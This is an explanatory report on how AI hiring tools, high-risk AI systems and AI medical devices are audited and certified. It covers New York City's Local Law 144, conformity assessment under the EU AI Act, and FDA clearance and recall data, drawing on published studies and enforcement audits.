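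US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group and deserves a closer look. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because it can occur by chance, especially in a small group. If an unbiased tool selects half of all applicants, it will select seven or fewer from a group of 20 about 13% of the time, giving that group a ratio of 0.7 or less. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either.

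Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 must publish that figure but may then keep using the tool. An employer that fails to post its audit breaks the law even if its tool's ratio is 0.95. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the score distribution. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them are men, the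 ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11.

### How many employers posted an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
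|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

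*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports a less systematic search that found 19 audits, five of them from vendors that the law doesn't cover. The two studies were companion projects, so the second count doesn't independently confirm the first. The main contribution of *Auditing Work* was its interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023.

These low numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might have posted no audit because it used no such tool, had never heard of the law or was still looking for an auditor. It might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or decided not to publish a bad result. It might also have used a tool but concluded that the law did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

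An outsider can seldom challenge an employer's conclusion that the law does not cover its tool, because coverage depends on how the employer uses it. If two companies buy the same ranking software, the one that treats the ranking as its most important criterion needs an audit, but the one that treats it as one factor among several does not. Job applicants cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said that employers can "sort of unilaterally opt out" of the law.

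The narrow definition came partly from lobbying. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that vendors wanted narrower wording. In their comments, civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept the test.

Employers with poor results also have a reason to keep them private. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, while withholding it risks a fine only if someone finds out that the law covered the employer. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published results may therefore be better than the unpublished ones, by an unknown amount.

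### What the published audits contain

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The results seem quite different in *Auditing the Audits*, for which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, from 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The two results are closer than they look. An audit may contain dozens of ratios, because it covers each sex, racial group and combination of the two. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and scattered at random, an audit with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one. The later sample was also much larger. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white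 group had a selection or scoring rate below four fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data make many of these figures unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it lacked this information for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 45 in 200 to 145 in 200, depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio could be from 0.45 to 1.45.

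By this method, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range easily, because the employer knows how many of the missing applicants its tool selected, but the law does not require auditors to report that number. If the tool selected 40 of the 100 in the example, and all were women, the ratio would be 0.85.

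The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. Some of these audits used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores. Such an audit provides no evidence about the tool, because random scores will produce similar results for every group however the tool treats real people.

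Eticas, a company that sells bias audits and auditing software, reached similar conclusions while automating the required calculations. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that employers can use data from any place and period. The mix of applicants in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They recommend using only data from the city from the past 12 months.

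They also object to a rule that lets auditors leave out any group making up less than 2% of the data. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 0.2% of the city's population, so an audit with representative data would never have to include them. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason. Eticas wants the city to abolish the rule, but a ratio based on five applicants would mean very little. Combining small groups' results across several years or employers would be more useful, as long as the audit explained how.

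More fundamentally, an impact ratio measures only whether a tool selects groups at similar rates, so a tool that ranked applicants at random would tend to score very well. The ratio also does not show who got a job, because recruiters, tests and interviews affect the outcome after the software ranks applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. Eticas sells broader audits and so has a commercial interest in recommending them, but its criticism of the ratio is sound.

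Auditors can also manipulate the calculation. One auditor told Groves et al. that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others described colleagues guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

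In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data, and how companies posted the results.

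Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had therefore made some attempt to comply. The comparison shows that DCWP overlooked likely faults in the audits it read, but it doesn't cover employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, an auditing firm that produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

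The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line, to complain about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also made little use of its enforcement workbook or of the technical experts in another city office.

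DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that non-compliance was not widespread, because most people who complained by telephone probably never reached DCWP, and most applicants would not have known they had grounds to complain.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult technical experts, ask for demonstrations of tools and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the state auditors had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because applicants are unlikely to complain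 about a tool if the employer hides its use.

The department has become more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. More staff would weaken the department's argument that it lacks the resources to look for violations itself. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, along with their pricing models and chatbots. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

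### What a better-drafted law could fix

The law has failed in three ways. Its test is too narrow, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the city has rarely enforced it. Better drafting would help most with the second problem, coverage.

Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Coverage would then depend on what the tool does, which its vendor could document. Gerchick and colleagues would also have employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. The city could also require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. A missing audit would then be either a violation or evidence of a false declaration. But the broader definition would cover many minor tools and remove an incentive for employers to give software less influence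 over their decisions.

The city could also improve the test considerably by rewriting the rules to require recent local data, results at the cut-off scores employers actually use, and a range of possible ratios where data are missing. It could add age and disability to the categories tested, although many employers have no data on applicants' disabilities. But an impact ratio cannot measure whether a tool picks good candidates, however the rules are written. Measuring that would require following people's careers, including those of applicants the employer rejected.

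A simple pass mark, the most obvious addition, would be easy to satisfy. If a tool selects 10% of men and 5% of women, the ratio is 0.5. If the employer lowers the cut-off so that the tool selects 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio rises to 0.89, although the tool now rejects women at twice the rate of men. An employer could pass this way and make the real selection at a later stage that nobody audits. A mark of 0.8 would work better as a trigger for investigation than as a limit.

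*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Unlike New York City's law, the Illinois law attaches a consequence to a discriminatory result, but Illinois has not required employers to publish any measurements. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, require detailed notices instead of audits, though courts may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

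Better drafting would help least with enforcement. Larger fines are probably unnecessary. At $1,500 a day, a single violation could cost $547,500 a year, more than the $365,000 that iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. But employers have had little reason to expect a fine. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power. Clearer wording would settle the point, and a right to sue would make applicants less dependent on the department. Eticas proposes that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems, much as engineers repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The city would still have to pay for enforcement staff and use them.

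### The case for the law

Local Law 144 has made employers publish information that certificates usually leave out, giving critics more evidence than most voluntary schemes do. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate need not reveal how its hiring tool treats different groups, whereas a New York audit gives the number of applicants and the selection rate for each. Gerchick and colleagues could find the gaps and errors in 116 audits only because the law required employers to make those audits public. They have released the results as an open dataset, so other researchers can check the calculations and follow the same tools over time.

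The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly supported the law's aims but criticised its design. One called it "the first pancake", which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. Some said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time and had given ordinary staff a reason to ask how the company used them. Eticas also welcomed the law as a step towards standard independent audits. These auditors and Eticas all earn money from auditing, but the changes they describe are plausible and resemble the effects of safety certification on Danish workplaces.

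Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on how fairly the recruiters who replace the software choose between them, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

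## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Unlike New York City's law, which sets one test for one kind of tool, the European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and combines certification, compliance and risk assessment. It sets legal duties for companies that develop AI systems, including risk assessment, and requires a certificate from an outside body for some systems. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets the requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. The company does this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring.

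### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It allows high-risk systems but regulates them in detail. The main requirement for limited-risk systems is to disclose that they are AI, and most other systems face no new requirements. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

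An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, exam scoring, credit scoring or sorting job applications.

The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A system intended for a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An EU provider that claims this exemption must document its reasons and register the system, whereas an employer in New York can decide that its system falls outside the rules there without telling anyone. EU providers cannot use the exemption for systems that profile individuals, as most tools that score applicants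 do.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale.

The risk management duty lasts as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider of hiring software must look for bias but has to decide for itself how large a gap between men and women is too large.

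### A hiring tool that its provider assesses

*Article 43* (European Commission) determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For every use listed in Annex III except biometrics, the provider must follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. A vendor of hiring software, for example, assesses its own system. *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the procedure.

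1. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and the way it will monitor it, match the documentation.
4. Someone signs an EU declaration of conformity on the vendor's behalf. The vendor takes responsibility for the declaration and keeps it for ten years.
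5. The vendor registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which can be digital.

The CE mark on a hiring tool means that the vendor has declared the tool compliant. ISO calls this a first-party declaration, but a buyer might easily mistake the mark for a certificate. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark, so a mark without a number means that no notified body was involved.

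Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that internal control is a one-time assessment. The provider must keep monitoring its product, but the procedure includes no later audits to confirm that it does. They also warn that passing a conformity assessment is often not enough to conclude that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement, and that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability claims. The four work for Germany's accreditation body, which oversees outside assessors, but they write in a personal capacity.

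### A biometric system that may need a notified body

Biometrics under the Act includes emotion recognition, such as software that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces, as well as remote identification and sorting people by their physical characteristics. The provider of such a system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a special legal status, or substitute specifications from the Commission. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body.

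Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider chooses a notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. The body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model itself only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking.

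If the system passes, the notified body issues a renewable certificate valid for up to four years, and the provider signs the declaration of conformity. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. A provider whose training data were inadequate must retrain the system before applying again.

| | Hiring tool | Emotion recognition, without harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
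| Who assesses | The provider | A notified body |
| Who signs the declaration | The provider | The provider |
| Outside certificate | None | Valid for up to four years |
| Who judges whether a change needs a new assessment | The provider | The notified body |
| Later audits by the assessor | None | Periodic, with optional tests |
| CE mark | No number | The notified body's number |

The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the usual system. A 2026 amendment changes this for some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission becomes responsible for any outside assessment of these systems and delegates the work to a notified body. The provider still pays but no longer chooses the body, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. In Gujarat,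 assigning auditors was combined with fixed fees and repeat measurements, neither of which the amendment provides for.

AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act for not treating a product as high-risk if it needs no outside check, even when its safety depends on AI. This excludes most custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues also found that some product procedures examined the AI system but not how the company managed it, and warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would allow assessments that examined only the management. The final text requires an assessment of both.

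### When a system needs a new assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A vendor would probably have to repeat the assessment if it replaced the model inside its hiring tool, or if it started selling a tool for ranking office staff as a way to rank nurses.

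When a system continues to learn after release, changes to it do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and included them in the documentation. This exception is sensible because a system that updated itself daily would otherwise need a new assessment every day. However, it gives providers an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A notified body could object to a vague description, but nobody outside the company reviews a hiring tool's documentation unless an authority asks to see it.

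### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to specify what that means in practice. The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A standard becomes harmonised when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers can use other methods, but they have to justify them.

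The presumption of conformity reduces argument on both sides, but a weak standard would give the same legal advantage as a strong one. The presumption also gives the people who write the standards a lot of influence. If a standard called for comparing men's and women's scores at the median, the method critics found inadequate in New York, a vendor could follow it and be presumed to have met the requirement it covered.

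The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system, is the only harmonised standard so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, once the Official Journal cited it. The other standards are still in development.

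EN 18286 was written for the Act, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it covers how a company organises its work, not how well a system performs. A provider of biometric systems can't use the internal control route by following EN 18286 alone, because it also needs standards for the system itself. If no more standards or substitute specifications arrive before the rules start to apply, every new biometric system in Annex III will need an outside assessment.

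### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The regulation attributes the delay mainly to the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

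Providers can still sell a hiring tool in the EU without a conformity assessment under the Act. Some will be able to continue after December 2027, when the rules take effect, because systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a tool before that date can keep selling the same model without an assessment until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

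The exemption will probably matter less for AI than it would for lifts, since few vendors go years without changing their software. But it still gives vendors a reason to release products early and delay major improvements, including those that would make the products safer.

### How many notified bodies are there?

The number of notified bodies designated for AI is unclear. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026) reported in March that the Dutch accreditation council had made the German company DEKRA the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems under the Act. An accredited body cannot issue certificates under the Act until a member state has designated it and notified the Commission.

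Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that several member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessment bodies. To speed up designation, the amendment lets a body that also certifies products such as medical devices submit a single application. Bodies already designated under the product laws may also assess AI in those products for now, if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

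Biometric systems have no such established group of assessors. Each body's designation will also be limited to certain codes. Three codes cover biometric uses, and others cover the underlying technology, such as systems that process images. A body with the code for emotion recognition but not the one for images could not assess the software that analyses shoppers' faces. Any one provider will therefore have fewer bodies to choose from than the total number designated.

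### Self-certification of an emotion recognition system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to carry out a complete assessment of a real system. They chose RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotions that software detects on the viewer's face. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt its model from published descriptions. They assessed it using a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, covering two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They did not have time to examine other dimensions that also carried a medium risk.

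The rebuilt model had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time. When Autischer and colleagues ran it, its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected of a model that could not tell the four emotions apart at all. The original system's documentation relied on accuracy, which hid this low confidence. The training images also lacked any record of age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the system for bias.

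They built a much larger model, added images and trained it again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 points |
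| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

The improved model passed on both dimensions. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so easier images may explain part of the increase. Still, the assessment clearly improved the software and the records, because the assessors could change the system and run it. A reviewer who saw only the original documents would have missed the low confidence.

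The case also shows the weaknesses of self-assessment. The model had to reach 60% accuracy, and Autischer and colleagues judged the racial gap to be "within an acceptable range", but neither limit came from a law or harmonised standard. They accepted the poor result for people over 70 because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They say the problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses. An outside assessor might have agreed, or asked for a warning to older visitors.

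The improved model's average confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, which suggests that it is now overconfident, but Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. The demographic labels came from software that estimates race, sex and age from a photograph, so errors in that software could hide or exaggerate differences between groups.

Autischer and colleagues stress that passing the assessment based on the Fraunhofer catalogue did not make the system compliant, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it does not replace the Act's own procedure. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a monitoring plan. Until harmonised standards for biometric systems exist, the provider would still have to go to a notified body.

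### What the certifier of PIP breast implants inspected

Notified bodies are much older than the AI Act, and their best-known failure involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system and an implant design that specified medical-grade gel. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and a French court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

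TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland replied that it too had been deceived, and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not the silicone.

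The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that the notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that year. French courts disagreed among themselves for several years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

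The certifier had therefore done most of what the rules required, and they did not require anyone to check whether the product matched the file. The EU later tightened the rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies resembles the one PIP went through, since both rest on a quality system and a design file. The Act gives assessors stronger powers, especially access to data and the right to run their own tests. However, Annex VII requires only "periodic audits", which need not be unannounced, and further tests during those audits are optional. A dishonest provider could submit a carefully built model for assessment and run a cheaper one for its customers, much as PIP did with its gel.

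This kind of substitution is easier with software, but it can also be easier to detect. A notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the model it assessed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could then make an unannounced visit and compare that fingerprint with the one for the model in use. This would work if the provider runs the model on its own computers, but not if it rents the model from a company that doesn't share the file.

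### Should providers assess themselves?

One argument for self-assessment is that an outside assessment costs money and delays the product, and small vendors have fewer sales over which to spread the expense. The amendment reduces this burden somewhat by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Skipping the outside check harms rejected applicants rather than the vendor.

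Providers also know their own systems best. The emotion recognition project supports this, since people who had rebuilt the model found a fault that was not apparent from its documents. But an outsider with access to the model could have run the same test. An outsider is most useful for deciding whether a result such as 45.6% for older people is good enough, because the provider has an interest in the answer.

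The shortage of assessors is the best reason for the present reliance on self-assessment. If every new hiring tool, exam scorer and credit model needed assessment by a notified body in December 2027, many would wait a long time, and assessors under pressure might do hasty work. This supports introducing outside assessment gradually, but not permanent self-assessment. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, taking into account how well internal control has worked and how many assessors are available.

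As with other first-party checks, the vendor has an interest in a good result. The penalties that defenders of the Act cite may do little to deter small vendors from ignoring the rules. National authorities can demand a provider's documents, order a system off the market and fine providers that break the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure as the limit for small companies. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000. If authorities examined 2% of such vendors each year and always caught and fined offenders, the expected cost of ignoring the rules would be €6,000 a year, less than the price of a thorough bias test. Having the product ordered off the market would hurt the vendor more, but would be just as unlikely.

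Unclear standards make the problem worse, because a provider that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it already meets. Notified bodies would also have little to measure against, since the Act sends biometric systems to them when harmonised standards are missing. The rule still makes sense, because the more the requirements leave to judgement, the more it matters that the assessor isn't selling the product. But that room for judgement also gives providers more to gain from looking for a lenient notified body.

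Authorities could also re-examine a random sample of self-assessed systems, much as Eticas proposed for audited tools in New York. This would show how often providers wrongly declare that their systems comply, which the Commission needs to know to judge whether internal control is working.

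## AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator

The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so nobody can check whether systems that pass a conformity assessment turn out to be safe. AI medical devices have a longer record in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of them goes back to 1995. By December 2025 the list contained 1,357 devices, more than three quarters of them for radiology. The FDA makes the final decision itself, so a manufacturer cannot take a rejected device to a more lenient examiner. Public databases record later malfunctions and recalls.

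### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* explains that the manufacturer must show that its device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent," to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes two other routes. A device of low to moderate risk with no predicate needs a De Novo request. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. In a news report on the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024, Hayes (2025) says 877 were cleared through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, so at most four had premarket approval.

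Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. It could run the software on a few hundred stored scans that experts have already labelled, and show that it finds about as many bleeds as a competitor's product. For patients to benefit, radiologists must also open the flagged scans sooner, doctors must act on what they see, earlier treatment must improve recovery, and false alarms must not delay care for other patients. The new product can match the competitor's and still not help patients if the competitor's product never helped them either.

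The earliest predicates were on sale before the law required such a review. According to *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices*, Congress recognised early on that equivalence to these products did not fully ensure safety, and in 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the procedure. Small differences could also add up over a chain of predicates. If the first product found 95% of bleeds, and reviewers accepted successors that each found two percentage points fewer than the last, the fifth successor would find 85%. The FDA can break a chain by barring a device from use as a predicate, and has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

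The FDA argues that comparing a new device with one already on the market still involves a lot of evidence. 510(k) submissions now average more than 1,000 pages and may include clinical data. The agency says that demanding more evidence for every device would delay useful products and take staff away from reviewing the most dangerous ones.

Much of that evidence is not public. Hayes reports that 505 of the 903 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Almost a quarter had none, and the public documents did not show whether the rest had one. Many of the studies were retrospective, meaning they used existing patient data. Only 29% of the studies included separate data for men and women, and 23% for different age groups, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients could seldom tell whether a device would suit them.

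### Updating a cleared model

Manufacturers want to retrain their models as they collect more data, and a new submission for every update would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets them submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

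A plan for the software that flags bleeding might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Extending the software to detect tumours would presumably fall outside the plan. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that the provider defined in advance. However, no outsider reviews that definition for a hiring tool, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device's change plan before the device goes on sale.

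The company runs the tests for each update itself, so a poor test in the plan could let through a series of bad updates. Older devices give some reason for caution. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 devices that received premarket approval between 2008 and 2019 and the 10,766 supplements, mostly requests for changes, that the FDA later approved for them. Devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled. The changes did not necessarily cause the recalls, because complicated devices probably need more changes and have more faults, and a company may request a change to fix a fault. But the FDA handled these changes through separate applications, while under a change plan it reviews many such changes only once, in advance.

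### Monitoring after clearance

A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, unlike a notified body's four-year certificate under the AI Act. The FDA relies instead on reports to a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions and injuries, and doctors and nurses may do so too.

A company that finds a serious problem can start a recall. The FDA reviews the proposed remedy, classifies the recall by danger (class I is the most serious), and monitors the results. Despite the name, a recall may only require the company to correct the software or warn users, and the device often stays in use.

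These reports work best for visible faults. Hospital staff notice when a scanner overheats. If software misses a small tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows that software read the first scan. Even a doctor who remembers that software read the scan may treat the miss as an ordinary error, since every such product misses some tumours.

### Recalls and clinical validation

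*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 to the agency's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). It counted 182 recall events, since one device can have several recalls and one recall can cover several devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended.

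Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The fast growth of the list inflates this share, because a device that the FDA cleared in 2024 could not yet have had a recall in its third year. The risk still seems to be highest early on, though. When Lee and colleagues estimated the time to first recall using a method that allows for the shorter follow-up of newer devices, about 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

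Lee and colleagues also compared devices by the type of clinical validation in their FDA summaries. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation, which tests a device on new patients. After adjusting for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, they estimated that a device without validation had 2.8 times the odds of any recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

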